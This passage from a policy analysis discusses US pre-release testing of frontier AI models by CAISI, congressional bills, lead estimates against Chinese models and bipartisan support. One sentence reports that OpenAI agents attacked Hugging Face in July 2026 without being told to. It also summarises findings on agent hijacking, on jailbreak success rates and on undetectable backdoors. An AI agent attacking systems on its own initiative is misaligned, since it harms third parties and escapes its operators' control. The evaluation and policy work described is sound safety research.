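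Establishing CAISI in law would help more, because officials could not then abolish it on their own. The House bill would do this and also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments. Energy has nuclear expertise and secure computing, but none of these moves would stop a president from dismissing the director or ordering the office to stay silent. To prevent that, the law would need something like Rasser's fixed terms and mandatory unclassified findings. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to an earlier plan to have intelligence agencies and industry executives shape reviews, because neither group would be independent.

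### Outside checks on the classified benchmark

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a narrower proposal by Mingyan Liu. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director sets the secret standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Government agencies would keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models.

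The centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI developers for income. They could check whether the benchmark's questions are sound, whether the scoring is consistent and whether a slightly different threshold would change which models are covered. This would be better than letting the NSA check its own work, and much quicker than setting up a new laboratory. The review would take extra time and money, which Liu considers manageable because the Defense Department already has contracts with the centres.

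The centres would be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. Congress could reduce that pressure by having another body, such as the Government Accountability Office, choose the assessors and receive their reports.

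Even with outside checks, the findings would stay secret unless someone had a duty to publish them. Congress could require a short public summary of each assessment within a fixed time, including any disagreement among the assessors. Officials could still withhold a summary, and the White House could still order CAISI to do so, but either would have to give the congressional intelligence committees a specific reason in writing.

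## Whether testing helps or hinders competition with China

People who say that government testing helps the United States compete with China are making four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Tests of Chinese models show officials how far behind those models are, and show customers whether they are safe to use. In its submission for the AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) asked the government to build the capacity to evaluate both American and adversary models.
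2. American test methods can become world standards. Rasser wants allies to recognise American evaluations first and to agree on common tests later.
3. A reviewed model sells better abroad. Rasser compares a security review to FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies.
4. A review on a known schedule costs less than a sudden ban. Rasser drew this lesson from the June 2026 shutdown.

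IFP, as an organisation, asked for the testing office to combine evaluations with intelligence about foreign chips and unreleased models, and to advise on the technical limits in export controls. Rasser speaks only for himself, and his claims have much less evidence behind them.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

The Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of China's leading models, and CAISI has published at least five reports. The earliest, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. When a common jailbreak was used, that model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared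 with 8 per cent for the American models.

| Chinese model | Report | Main result on capability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than V3.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | A modest improvement on V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
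| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to an American model six months older overall, and four months older in hacking |
| Kimi K3 (hacking only, with AISI) | July 2026 | Finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts |

CAISI (2026) estimates the lag by assigning each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each benchmark task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success on the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CAISI fits these values to the benchmark results, then looks for the date when American models had reached the Chinese model's ability.

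DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The eight-month gap is an average of gaps that vary widely by subject. On one mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent. On hacking challenges, DeepSeek scored 32 per cent, which CAISI had to estimate from a subset of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent. CAISI weights five subjects equally, so the hacking score is more useful than the average to officials who care mostly about hacking. The formula also gives each model a single number for ability, which poorly describes a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

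Still, the report is a good argument for independent testing. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public.

Other estimates are broadly similar. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind since 2023. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In November, the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

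The gap in rankings between US and Chinese models can be much smaller at any one moment. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but had dropped to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

In September 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But by May 2026 DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The May comparison used one American model and counted only tasks that both models solved, so it provides little evidence about the price of difficult work.

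### Whether a good score means a model is safe to use

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the September 2025 report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report's finding was narrower than that, namely that three DeepSeek models were easy to attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although it resisted CAISI's custom attacks less well than closed American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused CAISI's ten tasks that involved writing exploits.

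CAISI got these results by running the models on its own servers, so customers of Z.ai's online service might see different behaviour. Results can also vary by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. An attacker who downloads the model could also remove these refusals.

Hidden backdoors are a bigger gap. IFP warned in its submission that nobody can reliably detect them, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CAISI can therefore show that a model is insecure, but a clean result doesn't mean a bank or utility can trust the model.

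*Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. CAISI took 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking and at least 22 for GLM-5.2. It took seven days for Kimi K3, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent on that benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent earlier in July, so small differences between quick reports mean little.

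The large differences in the Kimi K3 report are more useful. The leading American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A 72-hour report could establish a difference like that, as long as a fuller report followed.

### How much of the lead a review would use up

A review of American models shortens their lead over Chinese models only by the time it adds to a release. Estimates of the lead measure different things. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind closed ones, while AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks. CAISI's estimate of eight months compares the best Chinese and American models overall. The table assumes that a review adds its full length to every release and that Chinese developers keep to their own schedule.

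| Lead with no review | Left after a 30-day delay | Left after a 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | 92 days | 62 days |
| 7 months (213 days) | 183 days | 153 days |
| 8 months (243 days) | 213 days | 183 days |

A 30-day delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, and a 60-day delay could use up half of it.

However, a constant delay shortens the lead only once. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the lead shrinks by a total of 30 days, however many models are released. The delay would grow if the testers fell behind. If one team took 60 days per model and a developer finished a new model every 49 days, as leading developers did in 2026, each model would be delayed 11 days longer than the one before.

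Two releases in the summer of 2026 illustrate how the difference between a 30-day and a 60-day delay could matter. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A 30-day delay would have moved Fable 5's release to 9 July, a week before Kimi K3's, while a 60-day delay would have moved it to 8 August, more than three weeks after. Customers would still have had older American models, but the delay would have had a real commercial cost.

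The table may overstate the loss because Chinese developers learn from American models. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through distillation. The House committee believes that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. A model that nobody outside the company can query is much harder to distill, so a later American release would delay some Chinese work as well. Nobody has measured how much of the delay would carry over to Chinese developers, but if half of a 30-day delay did, the lead would shrink by 15 days.

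### Reviewing alongside the developer's own tests

Rasser's parallel review could avoid most of this delay. If a developer spends six weeks testing a finished model, a 30-day government review that starts when that testing begins adds nothing to the schedule, and a 60-day review adds 18 days. A review that starts only after the developer has finished adds the full 30 or 60 days.

If officials test a model while its developer is still working on it, the model and its safeguards will change during the tests. It is probably best to measure dangerous capabilities early, with the safeguards off, and leave a few days at the end to check the safeguards on the version customers will get. A law that starts the testing period only when the developer submits a final version would lose most of the benefit of testing during development.

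Even when a review delays a release, the developer can continue its research. None of the waiting periods described above stops its staff from using the finished model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A month's delay in release therefore does not mean a month of lost research, though the company does lose revenue and customer feedback, and over time less revenue can mean less research.

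A release review offers limited protection if companies can use their models internally before release. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) worry that a company could use its models to speed up its own research until its internal models are far ahead of those the public can use. A longer wait before release would widen that gap, so officials would need to look at internal use as well.

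### Standards

American tests can become world standards only if other governments use them. So far the evidence is mostly of cooperation. NIST lists measurement practices and open questions from the international network of AI testing bodies, and CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3 together. Neither establishes that anyone has adopted an American standard. CAISI ran many of its tests of Chinese models in Inspect, which is AISI software. Britain gained that influence by making a useful tool, without any power to hold up a release.

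Keeping test questions secret makes a standard less useful because others can't repeat the test, but developers can train for a test whose questions are public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the federal testing office. Scale keeps the data private, and a foreign government can't check its own models on such a test unless someone shares the questions. Allies can get the questions by agreement, which gives them a reason to trust the United States, but other countries then have a reason to write their own tests.

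The aims can also conflict. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that a neutral technical body set the standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors apply them to every developer. Other countries are more likely to accept this than a system whose own minister announces that "American AI dominates". Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, compares Washington's tests to a tool in China's 2023 measures on generative AI. IFP notes in its submission that China's rules that year required models to follow the "core values of socialism", so a common standard would have to exclude political requirements.

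### The FedRAMP comparison

Cloud companies that want federal customers go through FedRAMP, and each agency can then rely on the same security authorisation instead of starting its own check from scratch. Rasser says this helped federal agencies adopt cloud services faster, and he expects an American AI review to speed up adoption by foreign buyers in the same way.

The comparison with FedRAMP is weak for two reasons. FedRAMP's customers belong to the same government that runs it, whereas a ministry in Brazil or India has no obligation to accept an American certificate. FedRAMP also assesses whether a service will protect the customer's data, which is what the customer wants to know. Testing whether a model can help make a virus protects the public, but it gives a hospital or a tax office little reason to choose that model. Tests of agent hijacking are closer to buyers' concerns.

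IFP made a related argument in 2025, that American companies would be more likely to become the world's preferred suppliers if their models were more reliable. It wanted research to improve that reliability. But it observed that most users can switch models very easily, which suggests that a certificate alone wouldn't keep them with a supplier for long.

Buyers' behaviour so far supports the sceptics. More than a year after CAISI's critical report on DeepSeek, the House committee found Chinese open-weight models in wide use in the American economy because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good. The committee compares them to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns about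 Chinese models and said that excellent open-source models "should be used". A certificate might still matter to governments and banks, which have formal purchasing rules, but Rasser gives no sales figures for any reviewed AI model, so this remains a prediction.

### A known delay or a sudden ban

Rasser's argument about predictability is stronger. Companies can plan for a scheduled review and include it in their prices, but they could not plan for the June 2026 shutdown, which interrupted customers' work and cut them off for 18 days. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, its analyst Sam Bresnick discussed in a Fortune article how cheaper Chinese models and uncertainty about American AI policy were influencing businesses' choices.

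But every model would go through a review, while shutdowns have been rare. A developer that finishes a model every 49 days releases seven or eight a year. If a review added 30 days to each, customers would wait about 220 days in total, compared with 18 days without service in a year with one shutdown like June's. The reviews would do less harm only if a day of shutdown were more than about 12 times as harmful as a day of waiting. It might be, since customers lose a product they have built on during a shutdown but can keep using an older model during a review. If the review ran alongside the developer's tests and added only five days, a day of shutdown would have to be just over twice as harmful.

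The saving also depends on the review replacing sudden bans, but government testing before release did not protect Fable 5 from one in June. Unless the law limits such orders, developers could bear the costs of both the review and the bans.

### The objection that Chinese models escape

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that mandatory tests before release would slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage to foreign ones. It argues that the market should produce standard tests instead, and warns that large companies would use the rules to hold back open-source competitors. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, recalls a similar argument against Biden's reporting rule, that sharing test results could cause the country to lose its lead. That argument applies poorly to Biden's rule, which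 imposed no waiting period, and much better to a compulsory 60-day review.

Critics of testing are right that no American test can delay a model's release in China. But the government still learns from testing Chinese models, as CAISI's reports show, and a testing requirement could also apply to foreign companies. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests requiring every model, whatever its origin, to pass the same tests before it enters the American market.

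That would reduce the Chinese advantage in the United States, because cloud providers and large companies would probably obey. It would not affect customers in other countries or attackers with their own servers. It could also hurt American open-weight developers. Testers should remove a model's safeguards before judging it, but a capable open-weight model may then fail regardless of where it was made. IFP would accept this for models that strongly favour attackers in hacking or biology, but it wants government support for the rest. A rule that failed most open-weight models would leave the world market to Chinese ones, which the House committee wants to avoid.

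### The objection to talk of a race

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is always "further", and that fear of China therefore becomes a permanent argument against caution.

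She thinks much of the fear rests on weak evidence. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks enough advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though people point to prominent researchers who returned to China. Chinese models have consistently been behind on benchmarks, yet the belief that China is about to win persists.

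This is awkward for the think tanks, because another CAISI report will not calm the debate if measurements don't change anyone's mind. And if the main reason for testing is that it helps to beat China, its supporters can say little to someone who claims that China is catching up and testing must stop.

Supporters of testing can partly answer the question of how far ahead is enough if the review has a deadline. A country with a four-month lead would still be ahead after a 30-day review, even if none of it overlapped with the developer's own tests. That calculation isn't possible for an open-ended slowdown. Supporters could also drop the race from their main argument, since a model that helps terrorists is dangerous to Americans whether or not China is ahead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese policymakers are concentrating more on efficiency, adoption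 and uses in the physical world than on the most advanced model. If so, a short delay at the frontier matters less than the price and availability of what American companies already sell.

### Checking that the other side has slowed down too

In August 2026, Fist and colleagues at IFP tried to address the harder case, in which the danger might justify slowing some research. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had by then asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP's 2025 submission had treated security mostly as a way to protect an American lead. In the 2026 report, Fist and colleagues keep that aim, with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, but they also want the United States to have the option of an agreement with China.

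Under their version of pacing, officials would first specify which kinds of automated research were dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to new applications or safety work. Many AI products could keep improving in the meantime.

A country would agree to limits on its research more readily if it could tell whether its rival was keeping to them. Fist and colleagues therefore propose:

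- a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to build and try out verification technology
- shared hardware on which government, companies and non-profits could test it
- prizes for better methods, with money from philanthropy
- a data centre designed to be fully verifiable
- research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation
- ways for intelligence agencies to monitor AI computing without the other country's cooperation

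They also want Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability.

This answers the fear of falling behind better than another estimate of the lead would, because it would let each side check the other's conduct. But it is a long way off. Most of the list consists of prototypes and research, and China would have to accept inspections or equipment that it might regard as spying. The chip controls in the same report could make China less willing to do so. Monitoring data centres would not reveal what a finished model could do, and it would come too late for any model whose weights were already public. CAISI would still have to download and test those models.

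## Why the argument won support in both parties

Republicans and Democrats have sponsored AI testing bills together since 2024, and rivalry with China is only one of the possible reasons. Their agreement has limits. Committees have approved bills that would establish the federal testing office in law and give it more money, but they have not voted on two that would let officials hold up a release: Romney's 2024 bill and the compulsory-review bill of November 2026.

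### Mitt Romney's licence

On 16 April 2024 Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote to the colleagues who were planning the Senate's work on AI. They proposed that developers notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations and get a licence before releasing it (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). Officials would judge only whether the model had enough safeguards against the dangers of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. A low-risk model could get a licence for release with open weights, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

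Fist and colleagues at CNAS had asked for much the same nine months earlier, though the senators did not cite CNAS. They cited RAND's study of chatbots and biological attacks, a statement by Rocco Casagrande, and the final report of the commission that Eric Schmidt chaired before he set up SCSP. They also cited testimony by Jeff Alstott of RAND for the claim that the government might lack the legal powers to deal with dangerous models. The same claim later appeared among the findings in their bill.

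The senators cited RAND's work as evidence that models could assist a biological attack, but they used an out-of-date version from 2023. By April 2024 RAND had published the full trial, in which teams with a chatbot did no better than teams without one. The senators did concede that a determined person could already find much of the information online.

They did not persuade their colleagues. A bipartisan Senate report largely avoided the subject, and Romney complained in June that the country still had no rule against the most dangerous uses of AI, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

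On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which was milder than their framework. Developers would run a government-designed test and submit the results, and a new Commerce Department office would have 90 days to review the model. The office could prohibit a release if the safeguards were too weak, but the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval", according to Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill's text also included a version of uplift, requiring officials to measure a model's danger against a "baseline risk".

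That Congress ended 15 days after the bill was introduced, and Romney left the Senate. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no later action on the bill. The bill's failure is therefore almost no evidence of how the Senate would have voted.

### The bills that moved

Two days after Romney's letter, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. They wanted to establish the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in law and have it develop voluntary standards. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the whole bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

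The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July 2024 (*Executive Session*, 2024). A voice vote doesn't record who was against, so it shows only that the opponents didn't insist on a count. Among the amendments Cruz had won was one that, Transformer reported, required the president to forbid federal guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". He lost another, which would have required congressional approval for international agreements on AI. Young was the only Republican to vote against it, according to Communications Daily (2024).

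OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill, but it never reached the House floor. Congress Docket's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) dates the last action to 18 December.

Young and Cantwell reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, with Young now the lead sponsor, joined by Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat John Hickenlooper, according to the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The Office of Senator Todd Young said the new version reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk reported that it would require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, and would exclude China from international standards work unless China met certain trade conditions. The bill had still not advanced by early September, according to PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation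 Act of 2026* (2026).

None of the endorsements in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) came from CNAS, RAND, IFP or SCSP. This is weak evidence that they were indifferent, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. Their arguments may still have reached supporters. A software trade association justified its support by saying that Britain's institute has ten times CAISI's funding, a comparison that had also appeared in the CAISI+ memo.

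The House got further. On 25 June 2026 its science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million and one to lift a cap on the number of technical experts. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill. The committee reached unanimity partly by postponing decisions on funding and staffing, which matter most to whether CAISI can do its job.

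By 17 September the bill had not reached the House floor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass a package before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The package began as a draft that would also override some state AI laws, which Saxena describes as its most contested provision. If that provision stays in, CAISI's legal status could depend on a dispute over state laws that has little to do with testing.

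| Proposal | Sponsors | Could officials hold up a release? | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent | Yes, by refusing a licence | A letter to colleagues |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 | Cantwell (D) and Young (R) | No | Committee approval by voice vote |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent | Yes, after a review | Introduction |
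| Future of AI Innovation Act, February 2026 | Two Republicans and two Democrats | No | Introduction, as of early September |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill, June 2026 | Members of both parties | No | Unanimous committee approval |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | Yes, until the developer makes the changes the NSA recommends | Referral to two committees |

Congress has had little time to consider the stricter bills, so the table does not establish that it likes testing and dislikes vetoes, though that may be true. It had 15 days to consider Romney's bill. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced theirs one week after the November elections, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

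### Two papers that want a bigger CAISI

Outside Congress, the clearest agreement is between the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, and Third Way, a centre-left think tank with ties to the Democrats. The America First paper, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood), came out on 31 March 2026. Cole Salvador had also written the 2025 Just Security article with Janet Egan of CNAS. Third Way's memo, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton), followed on 20 August 2026.

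Both papers describe CAISI as badly short of money and staff and recommend that Congress establish it in law. Salvador and colleagues put its staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees and ask for $50–100 million a year. Sexton asks for "at least" $100 million, the top of that range, and credits the figure partly to the America First paper.

CAISI's supporters want it for different purposes. Salvador and colleagues argue that only the federal government can comprehensively assess models for national-security capabilities. But they also want CAISI to help agencies adopt AI, give companies a place to ask for deregulation, and send security officials a quarterly report on competition with other countries. They argue that a better-staffed office could have foreseen the shortage of electricity for data centres years earlier.

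Sexton wants compulsory testing of each model, and a model that failed could not go on the market. CAISI or a private auditor licensed by the government would run the process. He objects that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block a model.

In the America First paper, Salvador and colleagues neither propose blocking models nor argue against it. They rely on voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary, confidential reports from them, and they want CAISI to fight burdensome regulation abroad. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, under their plan it would warn the developer and senior officials, and the developer would choose what to do. Under Sexton's plan, the model would stay unreleased until the developer had fixed it.

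Sexton denies that he wants to give the government "a standing veto", arguing that it already has one. He is referring to the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic. He has a point about that order, but his proposal would make the government's power more predictable without removing it. A rule that keeps models off the market if they fail testing is still licensing, even if its procedures are fair.

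Both papers also call for a law to protect against political interference, but from different politicians. Salvador and colleagues worry that a later administration will use CAISI for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) work, and they want Congress to forbid this, though they concede that the office has never done any. Sexton suspects that the current administration is predisposed to punish Anthropic. Each side can therefore support the same law as protection against the other. This may be a stronger basis for agreement than a shared view of the danger, because the two sides don't have to agree on what should happen after a test.

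### Which explanation fits the record

Limiting tests to a short list of weapons-related harms avoids the arguments about bias and speech that divide the parties. Romney's group named disinformation, bias, privacy and jobs as real concerns but left them to other laws. Their bill then barred officials from requiring tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. Cruz attacked the equity language in the 2024 bill, and Salvador and colleagues attack DEI, but neither the reported amendment nor the paper contains an objection to testing for weapons.

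The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how people could lose control of very capable AI, praised the framework but objected that its short list of risks covered only misuse. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI asked the senators to include systems that cause a catastrophe even though their users mean well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a small example of what the list left out, since nobody had told them to do it.

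The unanimous House vote is weaker support for this explanation than it looks. On the same day, the committee voted 29–0 to give university researchers access to computing power, and unanimously approved most of the other AI bills before it, including one on AI education. Those bills won Republican votes without a list of weapons. Committee leaders also kept disputes off the agenda. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, said the majority had threatened to withdraw a bill on data centres' energy and water use if she offered an amendment about nearby communities. Members may have been willing to approve any modest AI bill that both parties' leaders had already agreed on.

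Respect for the defence and intelligence agencies helps to explain why politicians in both parties take the danger seriously. Romney's group quoted warnings from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, and their bill required the new office's head to have national-security experience. But this respect does not adequately explain why politicians would support CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department. The June 2026 executive order gave the leading role to the NSA and did not mention CAISI. Ilona Cohen, a former lawyer in the Obama administration, told Axios that the office's absence was "hard to ignore". The White House replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Gottheimer and Lawler also chose the NSA as the tester, so respect for the security agencies could lead politicians to take testing away from CAISI.

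**Rivalry with China.** The April 2024 framework was about mitigating "extreme risks". By December, after Trump had won the election, the same senators had put "preserving American dominance" in the title and replaced the licence with a review that presumed approval. The new title was probably aimed at the incoming administration, but the senators had promised from the start to protect the country's lead over its adversaries, in statements published in the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. People who want fewer rules also cite competition with China. FedScoop quoted Erin Houchin, a Republican who co-sponsored Obernolte's June draft, as warning that state laws would make America fall "behind China". Fear of China therefore can't explain by itself why someone would choose testing.

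Support in both parties predates Mythos, the hacking model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The Senate committee had approved the first Young–Cantwell bill almost two years earlier, and the America First paper had come out the week before the announcement. Even compulsory testing had sponsors from both parties by September 2025, when Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill.

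An Anthropic model may have made the subject more urgent. In May the company gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of it, and in November Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cyber threats, as ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reported. One of them, with a Democratic co-sponsor, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, similar to the review board that Egan and colleagues had proposed in their work for CNAS. But the four bills deal with defending networks and investigating attacks, not testing models before release.

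Of the four explanations, the short list of harms fits the texts best, because it explains both what the sponsors removed and what they kept. This is still an inference from a few documents, and a survey experiment would be a better test. Researchers could describe one testing law to randomly assigned groups of voters or congressional staff, varying only the reason given for it. A drop in Republican support when the law also covered bias would favour the short list, while rivalry with China would be the better explanation if support rose only when the description mentioned China. The effect of Mythos could be tested by tracking sponsorship of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which had four sponsors when it was introduced, six weeks before the model was announced. A rush of new sponsors after April would suggest that legislators changed their minds because of the model.

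Ordinary polls are less useful here. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But the question did not cover government testing, and a voter angry about a data centre next door would give the same answer as one afraid of engineered viruses.

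### RAND, its funders and the science committee

A less flattering explanation is that a small, well-funded network persuaded both parties. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's AI order, including the reporting requirement for large models. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work that included AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics believed that a donor's particular fears were influencing federal policy.

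RAND did not deny that it had helped. It replied that government agencies had asked for its analysis and that its job is to give policymakers research and advice. This is a fair answer to the charge of secret lobbying, but it doesn't address the concern about who decides which questions RAND studies. A funder who cares about pandemics can get more pandemic research done without influencing the findings.

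Some evidence suggests that the funding did not dictate results. Soon after the Politico report, RAND published its chatbot trial, which found no benefit, a result that an alarmed donor is unlikely to have asked for. The influence is easier to see in how politicians used RAND's work, as in the Romney group's letter and bill.

Leaders of the House science committee from both parties, including the Republican chairman Frank Lucas and the senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren, also wrote to NIST that month with doubts about its plans to award research money through the new AI Safety Institute. They asked how NIST would choose the recipients, and complained that findings in AI safety were often self-referential and had not been through enough outside criticism. Press reports connected the letter to a planned award to RAND.

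The committee that wrote this letter voted unanimously for CAISI in June 2026. Its membership and the evidence had changed somewhat by then, but the two positions are also compatible, because a lawmaker who distrusts research from privately funded groups has a good reason to want the government to do its own tests. The letter's demand for outside criticism is harder to satisfy now that the White House has stopped CAISI from publishing most of its work.

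### Where the agreement stops

In September 2026 President Trump rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on audits and internal controls. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It does not commit any company to giving CAISI a model.

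The accord shows that Trump will accept some checking of AI companies, provided that no law requires it. Several Republicans in Congress want more. Hawley and Lawler have both sponsored legislation to make testing compulsory, so the disagreement is between the White House and some Republicans as well as between the parties.

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a compulsory testing law in the House without Republican help, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so even a united Democratic Party might need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The votes so far are a poor guide to whether that many Republicans would support a compulsory law, because those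 votes were only about an office that cannot stop a release.
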